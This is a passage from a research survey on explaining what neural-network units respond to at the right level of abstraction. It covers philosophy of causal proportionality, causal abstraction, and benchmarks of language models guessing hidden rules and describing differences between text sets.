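| Description | Right amount of detail among English texts? | Do the texts it covers still set off the unit when we add French texts? | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains a digit | yes | no | widest |
| contains a digit, in an English recipe | no, too narrow | yes | narrowest |
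| contains a digit, in an English text | yes | yes | in between |

"Contains a digit" is proportional on the tests so far but isn't stable, whereas the description about recipes is stable but not proportional. Adding "in an English text" moves a background condition into the description without changing where the unit fires, and nobody would know to add it after testing only on English.

### Must a cause be proportional?

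Shapiro and Sober (2012), in *Against proportionality*, criticize the requirement that a statement of a cause include no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. In their counterexample, as Woodward describes it, a quantity Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, it seems obvious that this caused Y to be 6. Yet "X is 3" is more specific than necessary, because "X is 3 or 22" would have been enough. Under the requirement, then, X being 3 would not be a cause of Y being 6.

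Woodward agrees that proportionality can't be a condition for the truth of causal claims. He also drops the part of his earlier definition that required different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. A formula for an effect Y shows everything that Y depends on, even if two values of a cause X give the same result.

This answers the counterexample but weakens the principle. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, points out that the revised version no longer ranks "red" above a complete list of shades that records whether Sophie pecks at each. Woodward accepts this. Once we know that the target is red, its exact shade makes no further difference to the pecking, so we may leave the shade out, but we don't have to. By the same standard, "pets" is no better than a list of every possible input and whether the neuron fires on it. "Pets"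 is preferable because it is shorter, which is what minimum description length measures.

Shapiro and Sober's example resembles a polysemantic unit, such as one that fires on birds and on legal clauses. In both cases, a cause can explain one event well but leave out part of the general pattern. "It mentions a bird" is a good explanation of why the unit fired on a sentence about a sparrow, but "birds" is too narrow a description of when the unit fires because it omits legal clauses.

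### Franklin-Hall's objection about variables

Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's earlier definition doesn't favor "red". A causal claim compares what happened with some alternative, and the definition puts almost no limit on which alternatives are allowed. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, so "scarlet rather than cyan" fits the definition as well as "red rather than not red". A test of a unit has the same weakness if all the positive examples are Dalmatians and all the negative ones are tax forms, since the labels "Dalmatian" and "dog" will both get perfect scores.

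Franklin-Hall argues that requiring the alternatives to cover every possibility goes too far the other way. Sophie might also peck if somebody offered her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "A red target, food, tickling or stimulation" covers more possibilities than "red", so it would count as a better explanation, although it is much less specific about what happened.

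Requiring stability doesn't solve this. The combined cause depends on more background conditions than "red" does, because each way of making Sophie peck has its own, but we can add those conditions to the cause. The result is something like "any complete set of circumstances in which Sophie would peck", which is proportional, covers every possibility and is perfectly stable. The equivalent for a language model is "texts that set off this unit", which has perfect precision and recall on every collection, but nobody could use it to predict anything.

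Woodward's reply about cyan is convincing. His revised principle is for comparing claims that use different variables. "Red rather than not red" shows what would happen with crimson, blue and every other color, while "scarlet rather than cyan" covers only those two colors.

Woodward's reply about the combined cause depends on the difference between a variable and its values. One target can't be both entirely red and entirely blue, so these are two values of a single variable. But Sophie can see a red target with or without being tickled, so color and tickling are separate variables. A blindfold would also stop her from reacting to red but not to tickling. Woodward treats them as separate causes because combining them would lose this information.

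Blanchard gives another reason to prefer "red" to the combined cause. From "red" we learn that changing only the target's color would have prevented this particular peck. We can't learn this from the combined cause, because it leaves open the possibility that somebody was tickling Sophie. Blanchard adds that a list of causes is a good answer to a general question, such as why pigeons peck. Descriptions of units usually answer general questions, so "birds, and also legal clauses" is acceptable for a polysemantic unit.

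These replies work for Sophie, but Woodward's test for separate variables is harder to apply to text. A text can mention a dog, a cat, both or neither, so "mentions a dog" and "mentions a cat" are separate variables, and "mentions a pet" combines them in the way he wants to avoid. But in a picture of a single animal, dog and cat are alternatives, so "pet" is fine. Woodward doesn't give a general rule for when to combine variables. His blindfold example suggests that we should find out whether the network recognizes dogs and cats in one way or two, which the inputs alone may not show.

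Proportionality may also be too strict for short descriptions. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo object that it counts against any simplification that loses some information about the effect. Nearly every short English description loses some, but it can still be useful, as "pet" is for a neuron that responds to pets other than goldfish. Woodward allows for cases where the omitted details almost never matter, and he accepts that people may weigh the drawbacks of including rare exceptions. The acceptable number of exceptions then depends on their possible consequences.

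### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way to check whether a simple account of a network matches what happens inside it. Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks from earlier work on when one causal model is a simplification of another.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers. Somebody proposes that it first adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, S, and then adds the third. They also propose that a particular group of neurons, N, carries S. We can test this by transferring activity from one run to another:

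1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It returns 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activity of N. If the account is right, this activity represents 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activity of N with the recording. The account predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

An answer of 12 supports the account. If the answer is still 6, the difference between the two recordings of N did not change the answer. If it is 15, N may already have carried the total of all three numbers. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is right.

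The general condition is that two procedures must give the same answer. We can intervene on the network and translate the result into the terms of the simple account, or translate first and make the matching intervention on the account:

τ(L(x, i)) = H(τ(x), ω(i))

L(x, i) is the state the network reaches on input x after intervention i. H is the simple account, τ translates network states into H's variables, and ω(i) is the intervention on H that matches i. The account is a faithful simplification if, for every input and intervention it covers, τ translates L(x, i) into the state H reaches on the same input after ω(i).

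Explanations at more than one level of detail can pass the test. N might carry 4 and 5 separately instead of their sum, and the third step would still give 12 if later layers only add the two numbers together. "N carries the first two numbers" is then correct, and so is "N carries enough to determine their sum". For the final answer, 4 and 5 are interchangeable with 3 and 6, just as scarlet and crimson are interchangeable for Sophie. Causal abstraction can confirm that both explanations are faithful, but it doesn't determine which to use.

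It also requires an account with definite values. S has exactly one value for any three numbers, but people can disagree about whether a software license or a joke about a contract counts as a "legal clause". Each definition gives a different account, and the same experiment might support one and contradict another. If a prediction fails, the network may not represent legal clauses at all, or the judge may have used the wrong definition. A phrase about when a unit fires also usually leaves out what the network does afterwards, so we need further assumptions to predict anything about the output from it.

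Choosing the translation τ raises Franklin-Hall's problem again. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm. A successful match is therefore good evidence only if the translation is restricted, for example to a fixed group of neurons or a simple formula.

### Faithful to what, and for whom

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these ideas to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal workings. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the activations it gives for each layer also closely match the network's, over some distribution of data.

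The network that adds three numbers can be explained as "add the first two, then the third" or as "add the last two, then the first." Both explanations always give the same total, so they match the network's behavior equally well, but they describe different internal steps. A label such as "legal clauses" doesn't describe any steps, so on its own it can be right only about when a unit fires.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right precision also depends on what people want to do with the explanation. A rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a much more exact one. Their discussion of levels of abstraction is about the difference between features and the larger circuits those features form, so it doesn't help us choose between "dog" and "pet".

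Woodward also points out that we have to specify which effect we want to explain before we can ask which details matter. If Sophie pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson, "red" is enough to explain whether she pecks but not how hard. Similarly, if a unit fires on all pets but most strongly on dogs, "pets" has the right amount of detail for predicting whether it fires, but predicting how strongly it fires requires something like "pets, especially dogs".

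## Experiments in which the hidden rule is known

Nobody knows the right description of a real unit in advance, so it is hard to count how often explainers choose the wrong level. Researchers can count these errors if they invent the rule themselves and ask a language model to find it. However, a short phrase can express each invented rule, while a unit in a trained network may respond to a mixture of things that has no short name. A model could therefore do well in these experiments and still do badly on real units, though a model that picks the wrong level for simple rules is unlikely to do better with more complicated ones.

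### Functions with known definitions

Early tests of this kind were small. OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons, for example, included 19 artificial puzzles. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions with known definitions. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate neurons by scoring how closely a word is related to a concept, such as "plants and botany", or imitate polysemantic neurons by scoring how closely it is related to either of two concepts. A third group returns facts, sometimes with an exception, such as the capital of any country outside Asia.

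In one experiment, language models could run each function on inputs of their choice and then had to describe it. The best model, GPT-4, failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. It usually found the main behavior but could miss an exception that affected a small part of the inputs, which made its description too broad. For example, "gives the capital of a country" also covers the Asian countries for which the function returns nothing.

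GPT-4 also had trouble choosing useful inputs. On the functions that imitated neurons, it scored 0.56 when it chose all its own inputs and 0.89 when it was given ten words to start with, two of them related to the concept. Without those words, it tended to begin with ones like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders or to The New York Times. Adding its own experiments to the starting words did not raise the score above 0.89. On the functions that returned facts, adding experiments to the starting examples raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

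These scores probably overstate how good the descriptions are. A judge scored each description by picking which of three inputs matched it. The two wrong options came from other functions, so a description that was somewhat too broad could still pass. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that less specific descriptions can still score well on this test. When a function had an exception, only two of the ten test questions were about it.

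### FalsifyBench

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) designed games that let them compare every guess with the true rule. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Each game has a hidden target category, such as "animal", and a subcategory of it, such as "vertebrate". The player, a language model, sees three examples from the subcategory and has 20 turns to name the target. On each turn it either makes a guess or proposes three new items and states its current hypothesis. A second copy of the same model acts as judge and answers whether all three items belong to the target category.

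Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of them, GPT-OSS-120B won 68% and GPT-5-Nano won 12%. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally did better than the others, though the two weakest players, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, were also reasoning models. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%.

Models won less often if they relied on positive tests, in which they proposed items they expected to fit their hypothesis. The rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78. This is because the games' examples suggest a hypothesis that is too narrow, such as "vertebrate" when the target is "animal", and positive tests can't expose that error, as Klayman and Ha pointed out. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning.

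The correlation across 12 models could arise because better models are better at everything, including choosing tests, but the same pattern appears within single models. Positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in games it won and 50% in games it lost. This doesn't prove that positive testing caused the losses, since a model might use it more in harder games. Mistakes by the judge don't seem to explain the pattern, because they had no clear effect on whether a model won.

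### One game, turn by turn

In one game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, the target was "artifact", meaning any man-made object. The three examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, all from the subcategory "electrical device".

The model started with the hypothesis "devices that use electromagnetic coils". It tested a transformer, an inductor and an electromagnet, which fit, as they were bound to. It then tried a capacitor, a resistor and a diode, which also fit despite having no coils, so the hypothesis was too narrow. A gear, a spring and a pulley fit as well, which ruled out "electrical or electronic components". When "happiness", "freedom" and "velocity" did not fit, the model guessed "tangible physical objects".

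That guess was too broad. The model had moved from coils to electrical parts to physical objects, and it now needed a somewhat narrower category. Its next hypothesis was instead that the words had two syllables. On turn 10 it found that a rock, a tree and a river did not fit, and it guessed "man-made components of engineered systems". This was close but too narrow, since a chair is man-made but is not a component of anything.

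The model then considered whether the words contained the letter "o", and tested "chair", "car" and "computer". All three fit the target, which refuted the hypothesis because "chair" and "car" have no "o", but the model guessed it anyway. A desk, a sofa and a lamp also fit. By then every item the judge had accepted was man-made, and the model could have dropped "components" from its earlier guess. Instead it guessed "non-living things" and later "countable nouns", although "rock", "tree" and "river" are countable nouns and had failed nine turns before. It used its last turn to test whether the words contained an "e".

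GPT-5.2-Chat won another game in seven turns. The target was "body part" and the examples were sense organs. The decisive test was a heart, a kidney and a lung, which fit the target though none is a sense organ. The model had tested outside its hypothesis once before, by including a neuron among some sense organs. That test was less useful because the answer was no, as "sense organs" predicted.

### How the guesses related to the rule

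Bertolazzi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-Mini, compare the player's hypothesis with the target at every test. For nearly all players, more than half of hypotheses were too narrow.

Starting with a narrow hypothesis was sensible under the size principle, because nobody told the players that the examples all came from a subcategory. Their narrow guesses therefore don't show that language models naturally guess too narrowly. An explainer that sees only a unit's strongest activations is in the same position as the players. FalsifyBench thus measures how well a model recovers from a misleading sample, and many of the models recovered badly. The share of tests that refuted the current hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. Llama-4-Maverick relied mostly on guessing, making about seven guesses per game.

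In games the models won, their hypotheses mostly broadened step by step toward the target. Hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the target were more common in lost games. For GPT-5.2-Chat, they made up nearly 40% of the turns in lost games, 27 percentage points more than in games it won. It also proposed at least one hypothesis about spelling, sound or wording in 92% of its lost games, though there was far more time for such hypotheses to come up because lost games ran for all 20 turns and won games averaged fewer than six. The stronger models also sometimes reached the right hypothesis and then abandoned it or ran out of turns without guessing it.

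Win rates depended heavily on the target category. GPT-5.2-Chat won every game about animals, but most models won between 0% and 30% of the games about artifacts. WordNet's artifacts include churches, missiles and blankets, which have little in common besides being man-made. A unit that responds to such a varied category may be especially hard to describe at the right level, even for an explainer that runs its own tests.

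### Remedies for confirmation bias

The two 2026 studies of rule-guessing changed different things. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make models test their guesses better. They used the number-triple game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960 and that Klayman and Ha later analyzed. A model sees one triple that fits the hidden rule, then alternates between guessing the rule and testing a new triple for 45 rounds.

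One example starts with the triple 12, −36, −36, and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. A model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal and tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6. Both triples fit the hidden rule, so the model keeps its guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have shown that the last two numbers can differ.

They measure confirmation bias by the ratio

I:C = (tests that don't fit the current guess) / (tests that fit it)

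A lower ratio means more bias. To calculate it, a language model translated each guess into a short program, and the program was then run on the triple that the player tested next. Of Wason's 29 human participants, the six who got the rule right on their first attempt averaged 1.79, and the others averaged 0.24. The language models' ratios ranged from 0.14 (about one test in eight fell outside the guess) to 0.72.

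The 11 model settings include three Qwen3 models twice, once with reasoning and once without. Success ranged from 6% to 73%, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. But turning on reasoning raised the largest Qwen3 model's success from 33% to 41% while lowering its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14, and the two smaller ones changed in the same directions. Reasoning evidently helped in some way other than better testing.

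The remedies are better evidence, since they compare the same model under different instructions. Two came from research on people:

- Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature.
- Dual-Goal asks for two rules, one for triples called DAX (those that fit the hidden rule) and one for triples called MED (those that don't). The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no.

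| Average success | No remedy | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The abstract reports an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but this matches the results only for the models with reasoning. For the models without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal made things worse. Neither remedy clearly changed those models' ratio.

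Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on tests that a model had written under the Think-in-Opposites instructions. After this training, Qwen3-32B succeeded on the number game 64% of the time without any special instructions, up from 41%. It also improved from 57% to 77% on a different game, in which the player must work out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 59% on the number game when trained on the larger model's tests, but showed no reliable gain on the machine game.

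One of their checks suggests that poor testing is only part of the problem. They gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and told them that all were equally likely. Without any remedy, the models found the right rule in 69% to 79% of games after at most four tests, compared with 21% to 41% in the main experiment. The games differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but coming up with the right rule seems to be a large part of the difficulty. With the list, Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models but raised their success rate by no more than about two percentage points.

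The ratio also reflects more than error, because some of the hidden rules were narrow, such as "all three numbers are cubes", and for those a test that fits the guess may be the right test to run.

### Whether models respect the size principle

In the usual pipeline, the explainer receives all its excerpts at once and can't test anything, so how it generalizes from fixed examples matters more than how it chooses tests. Two studies from 2025 used Tenenbaum's number game to examine how language models generalize from fixed examples, and both compared the models with the same large set of human answers.

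In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025), Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues told five models that a computer program had produced certain numbers and asked whether it would also produce another. If the program's output is 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly prefer "ends in 3" to "odd numbers", as the size principle predicts. The models showed little or no such preference when given only the question. A second game with cities instead of numbers gave a similar result.

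The models improved when the prompt first listed the properties of every number, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. GPT-4o's answers then came close to people's. It had correctly identified nearly all of these properties when asked about them directly, so missing information did not explain its earlier answers. Asking GPT-4o to reason from two worked examples had a similar effect. The smaller models benefited less consistently. The table shows how often each model answered yes in the number game, where people answered yes 24% of the time.

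| Model | Question only | With properties listed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 7% |

Saying yes too often corresponds to a description that is too broad, and saying it too rarely to one that is too narrow. By this rough measure, Llama-3-8B generalized far too widely when given only the question, and GPT-3.5 hardly generalized at all. But a model can say yes about as often as people do and still give different answers from theirs. Llama-3-8B's rate of yes answers fell to 23%, but it still followed the smallest fitting rule less closely than GPT-4o did.

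Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found the opposite fault in OpenAI's o1-mini. They gave it 255 sets of one to four examples and asked about every number from 1 to 100. After a single example, such as 15, it accepted little besides that number, while people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of five. With four examples, its answers were about as close to a Bayesian model's as people's were.

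To find out why, they compared the answers with several versions of the Bayesian model. The figures below measure the difference between two sets of answers, from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Difference from people | Difference from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| full model | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| always picks the smallest hypothesis that fits | 0.66 | 0.42 |

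The version that always picks the smallest hypothesis was the best match for o1-mini and the worst for people. The hypotheses included single numbers, so after seeing only 15, the smallest one that fits is "15". With 10 and 70, no single number fits, and a rule such as "multiples of ten" becomes the smallest option. In other words, o1-mini appears to apply the size principle without the prior that normally keeps it in check. (People's answers fit slightly better without the size principle, so these data support it less clearly than Tenenbaum's did.)

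The two studies are evidence against a general tendency of language models to guess too narrowly or too broadly. On the same game, the direction of the error depended on the model, and for some models an extra paragraph in the prompt changed it substantially. The level of abstraction of an explainer's descriptions is therefore worth rechecking after a change to either the model or the prompt. The results also suggest having the explainer list several properties of each excerpt before it chooses a phrase, which would be easy to try. Neither study tested this on real units.

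### Newer models

Newer models have superseded all the main ones used in these experiments, including GPT-4 in FIND, o1-mini in the number game, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2-Chat, the top scorers in the two 2026 studies of rule-guessing. Current explainers may well do better, so the success rates matter less than the kinds of mistakes the models made.

Other games suggest that models still made these mistakes in 2026. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play Eleusis, a card game in which players infer a secret rule, and rated their boldness from overcautious to reckless. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 models in games where a hidden factor or a biased sample makes the wrong cause look right. The best achievable survival rate was about 82%. Every model fell well short of it, and more computation for reasoning did not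 consistently help. Those games test whether a player mistakes a correlate for the cause more than whether it describes the rule at the right level. An explainer that reads a fixed set of excerpts is even less likely to notice a correlate than a player who can experiment.

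## Held-out tests of hypotheses about differences between sets of texts

An explainer that reads a fixed set of excerpts can't run experiments, but researchers can still check its descriptions on texts it hasn't seen. They have developed these checks furthest for differences between two sets of texts, such as real and fake hotel reviews. A language model reads samples from both sets and proposes descriptions of the difference, which this literature calls hypotheses. A judge then counts how many other texts from each set fit each description.

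The method can describe a unit if one set contains inputs that activate it and the other contains inputs that don't. It can also compare the outputs of two models. For example, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that Grok 4 was more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions.

### Proposing and checking descriptions

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, called their explainer a proposer and their judge a verifier. Their system worked in three steps:

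1. Choose representative samples. Because the two sets may overlap, a few random texts might not show how they differ. A classifier learned to tell the sets apart, and the system picked texts that it classified most confidently.
2. Propose descriptions. GPT-3 read five texts from each set and completed a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". The system repeated this with different samples until it had 60 candidates.
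3. Check them. A second model looked at 400 random pairs, with one text from each set, and answered questions such as whether sentence A was more positive. The system kept the five candidates that best separated the sets.

They tried this on 54 pairs of sets that people had already described, and rated the best of the five descriptions for each pair.

| System | Same meaning | Close | Only correlated | Unrelated |
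|---|---|---|---|---|
| smaller GPT-3, no judge | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 |
| smaller GPT-3 with a judge | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| the same, with extra training | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| larger GPT-3 with a judge and extra training | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The best system's reported 76% success rate combines the first two columns. "Close" includes errors in the level of abstraction, such as "is about sports team" when the right answer was "is about sports". One correlate was "people needs shelter" for texts about an earthquake.

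Descriptions based on only five texts are likely to be narrow. One candidate was about the use of the word "turned" to show that the weather had turned. Choosing the texts that a classifier classifies most confidently can make descriptions even narrower, for the same reason that choosing the texts that activate a unit most strongly can. The system partly offset this by sampling from the most confident 20% and from all the texts, as well as from the top 5%.

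Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, gave the explainer up to 25 texts from each set and told it what the user wanted to learn. They also limited how much more often any single word could appear in one sample than in the other. This discouraged descriptions such as "uses the word 'hey' more often", but it would also hide the right answer for a unit that responds to a single word.

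Another change was to rewrite comparisons as properties that a single text can have. "Is more likely to include slang or colloquial terms" describes a whole set, so a judge can't say whether it is true of one text. A language model rewrote it as "includes slang or colloquial terms". One harder case came from comparing reviews of American Airlines and Delta, where the system proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". That will almost certainly be more common in reviews of American, even if Delta's staff are just as unfriendly. Comparing the staff requires removing the airline's name from the hypothesis.

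### The validity score

The 2023 system worked from half of each set, and the other half was reserved for testing. The validity of a description h is

V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over set A) − (average of T(h, x) over set B)

where T(h, x) is how certain the judge is, from 0 to 1, that h is true of the text x. With yes-or-no answers, V is just the difference between two percentages. It is 1 if the description is true of every text in A and none in B, and 0 if it is equally common in both.

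Suppose two models each write 100 stories that the explainer hasn't seen, and model A writes about pets more often.

| Description | True of A's stories | True of B's stories | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions a dog | 18 | 8 | 0.10 |
| mentions a pet | 30 | 10 | 0.20 |
| mentions an animal | 50 | 30 | 0.20 |

"Dog" scores low because it leaves out other pets. "Animal" scores as well as "pet" because the extra stories it covers are equally common in both sets and cancel out. If A also wrote two more stories about wild animals, "animal" would score highest, at 0.22, although pets would still account for nearly all of the difference. Validity is therefore lower for descriptions that are too narrow, but it can be just as high, or even higher, for ones that are too vague.

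One remedy is to score only the texts on which two descriptions disagree. Twelve of A's stories and two of B's mention a pet but no dog, so broadening the description from "dog" to "pet" adds 0.10. Twenty of A's stories and 20 of B's mention an animal but no pet, so broadening it further to "animal" adds nothing, and on this evidence "pet" is the right level.

For a description of a unit, validity (V) equals recall minus the share of non-activating texts that the description covers. If the unit rarely fires, V can be high even when precision is very low. Suppose a unit fires on one text in 10,000, and a description covers all of those texts and 1% of the rest. The description's validity is 0.99, but only about 1% of the texts it covers activate the unit.

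The 2023 system used a language model instead of human judges to filter its candidate descriptions. Zhong and colleagues later had people judge some of the surviving descriptions on the reserved texts, and published 13 that passed. The model's scores for these averaged 0.29, while people's scores averaged 0.12 and were lower for all 13. Some drop is normal when researchers select descriptions for their high scores and then test them on new texts, but the model may also have been too generous. In the instructions for human judges, Zhong and colleagues warned against one such mistake, which is to count a review that praises a flight as mentioning a good breakfast.

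### How a goal affects the level

Two sets of texts usually differ in several ways, and the user's goal determines which differences are relevant. The 2023 work included 300 artificial problems in which the sets had a relevant difference and a more obvious but irrelevant one. For example, when the user had asked about topics, one set might be in English and mostly about sports, and the other in French and mostly about art. GPT-4 found the relevant difference 27% of the time with both a goal and a judge, 15% with only the judge, 8% with only the goal, and 5% with neither.

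When similar answers also counted, the best result rose from 27% to 53%. The grading instructions gave "sports team recruiting new members" as an example of an answer similar but not equivalent to "sports". So about half of the best system's acceptable answers were only similar, and some of these probably had the right subject at the wrong level of abstraction.

The right level of abstraction can also depend on the goal. For the goal of understanding writing style, the 2023 scoring guide gives "write in first person" full marks for relevance and "use the word 'I'" only partial marks. Somebody investigating a keyword filter would want the reverse. On 100 realistic problems, stating the goal raised the share of fully relevant candidates from 52% to 79%, but relevance was rated separately from validity, so a relevant candidate could still be false.

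### Learning from wrong predictions

In both of these systems, the judge could reject a description but not help to improve it. HypoGeniC, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, uses mistakes to write better ones. It keeps a bank of descriptions and tries the most promising on each new training example. Each description has a reward:

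reward = share of correct predictions + α√(log t / n)

Here n is the number of examples on which the system has tried the description, t is the number of training examples so far, and α sets the weight of the second term, which favors descriptions with few trials. When enough descriptions get an example wrong, the system adds it to a pool. Once the pool is full, the language model writes new descriptions to explain the examples in it. If every description in the bank is about dogs, the pool will tend to fill with examples about cats and hamsters.

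HypoGeniC reached 100% accuracy on an artificial task in which customers always bought shoes that matched their shirts. On real tasks, it beat prompts with a few worked examples by 13.9% at spotting fake hotel reviews, 3.3% at predicting which headlines would be more popular, and 24.9% at doing the same for tweets. The tweet figure is inflated because safety filters interfered with some of the comparison models. Good predictions don't show that each description is at the right level of abstraction. A set of separate descriptions for dogs, cats and hamsters can predict as well as the single description "pets".

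### Starting from features

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, which works in the opposite order. The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize whole texts. It then selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as which headline got more clicks. Finally, a language model describes those features. The selection can therefore use every training text instead of the few that fit in a prompt.

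They measured how well a property predicts an outcome Y by its separation score:

S = |average Y when the property is present − average Y when it is absent|

In the story example, let Y be 1 for A's stories and 0 for B's. The separation score is then highest for "pet", at 0.31, compared with 0.22 for "dog" and 0.21 for "animal". But this score has the opposite weakness to validity, because it doesn't depend much on how many texts a description covers. A phrase that occurs in one of A's stories and none of B's would score 0.50, more than "pet".

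Movva and colleagues also proved that a good description of a predictive feature must itself be predictive. If Y lies between 0 and 1, the separation scores of the feature and its description differ by at most

δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(share of texts the description leaves out, share on which the feature is silent)

Suppose a feature fires on 4% of texts and has a separation score of 0.30, and its description has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8. Then δ is about 0.21, so the description is guaranteed a score of only at least 0.09 or so. If recall and precision are both 0.95, the guaranteed minimum rises to about 0.25. A description that is much too narrow or too broad has no useful guarantee.

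On three real datasets, 45 of the 60 descriptions from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods. Even before the explainer writes anything, the size of the autoencoder affects how specific the descriptions will be, because more features give finer concepts. A single feature for pets in a small autoencoder might become separate features for dogs and cats in a large one. According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026), the software's guidelines suggest 64 features for about 1,000 texts and 1,024 for about 100,000.

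### How often the methods recover known rules

Accurate predictions on real data don't reveal whether a method found the true rule or a good substitute. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, therefore combined seven real tasks with five artificial ones, for a total of 194 datasets. In one artificial task, the rule might be that students with an A in math get into college. The explainer reads descriptions of the students and has to work out both which details matter and how. The score is

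discovery rate = share of true factors found × average correctness of their stated effects

An explainer that finds four of five factors and describes their effects with an average correctness of 0.75 scores 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. This score resembles recall, since naming factors that don't matter doesn't lower it.

All four models used HypoGeniC for the main tests. The best, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, recovered 93.8% in the easiest setting, with one factor and no noise. The discovery rate fell steeply when the tasks became harder:

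- With more random errors in the outcomes, the same model's rate dropped to 40.0%.
- With more irrelevant details in the texts, it dropped to 38.3%.
- Combinations of two factors caused little trouble, and two models even did better on them than on single factors. With more complex combinations, the best rate was 38.8%.

The models also relied on prior knowledge. Several recovered every rule in the easiest versions of the college and shoe tasks, but the best scores on two tasks about voters and personality were 66.7% and 48.3%. When Liu and colleagues reversed the college rules, so that students with an F in math got in, most models still found the simple rules, but the average discovery rate for complicated ones was below 15%. Current models may score higher than these older ones, but an explainer that favors plausible rules is a particular problem for anyone looking for unexpected behavior.

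A description can sound right but be at the wrong level of abstraction. In one example, the true rule was that people who criticize conservative institutions, advocate for social justice and oppose corporate tax cuts tend to vote Democratic. The explainer's description was that voters who support "Democratic policies like universal healthcare and climate action" tend to prefer the Democrats. This is broader than the rule and close to circular, and it includes two policies that aren't in the rule.

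### When topic or source explains the difference

A well-known dataset was supposed to contrast subjective sentences with objective ones. Zhong and colleagues' 2022 system described the two sets as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries, and the dataset's original paper confirmed these sources. Researchers had been using the dataset to test whether models recognize subjectivity, but a model could do well on it just by recognizing reviews.

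Differences in topic can mislead in the same way when we compare two models. Suppose both models recommend seeing a doctor in 40% of their medical answers and 5% of their cooking answers. If we asked one model a larger share of medical questions, it would recommend seeing a doctor more often overall, even though both models do so at the same rate within each topic.

| Answers that recommend a doctor | Model A | Model B |
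|---|---|---|
| medical questions | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| cooking questions | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| all questions | 33 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

The hypothesis "recommends seeing a doctor" has a validity of 0.21, although the two models behave identically on each topic, because they were asked about different mixes of topics. Testing it on held-out answers would confirm the 0.21, since those answers come from the same mixes. The simplest solution is to give both models the same questions.

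When researchers can't choose the texts, they can compare texts that share background properties, such as topic. Xu and colleagues adapted HypotheSAEs to do this for properties the researcher specifies, called covariates. For each text, they subtract the average for its topic from both the feature's activation and the outcome. In the example above, this removes the apparent difference between the models entirely. They also give rare topics extra weight so that common ones don't dominate the selection.

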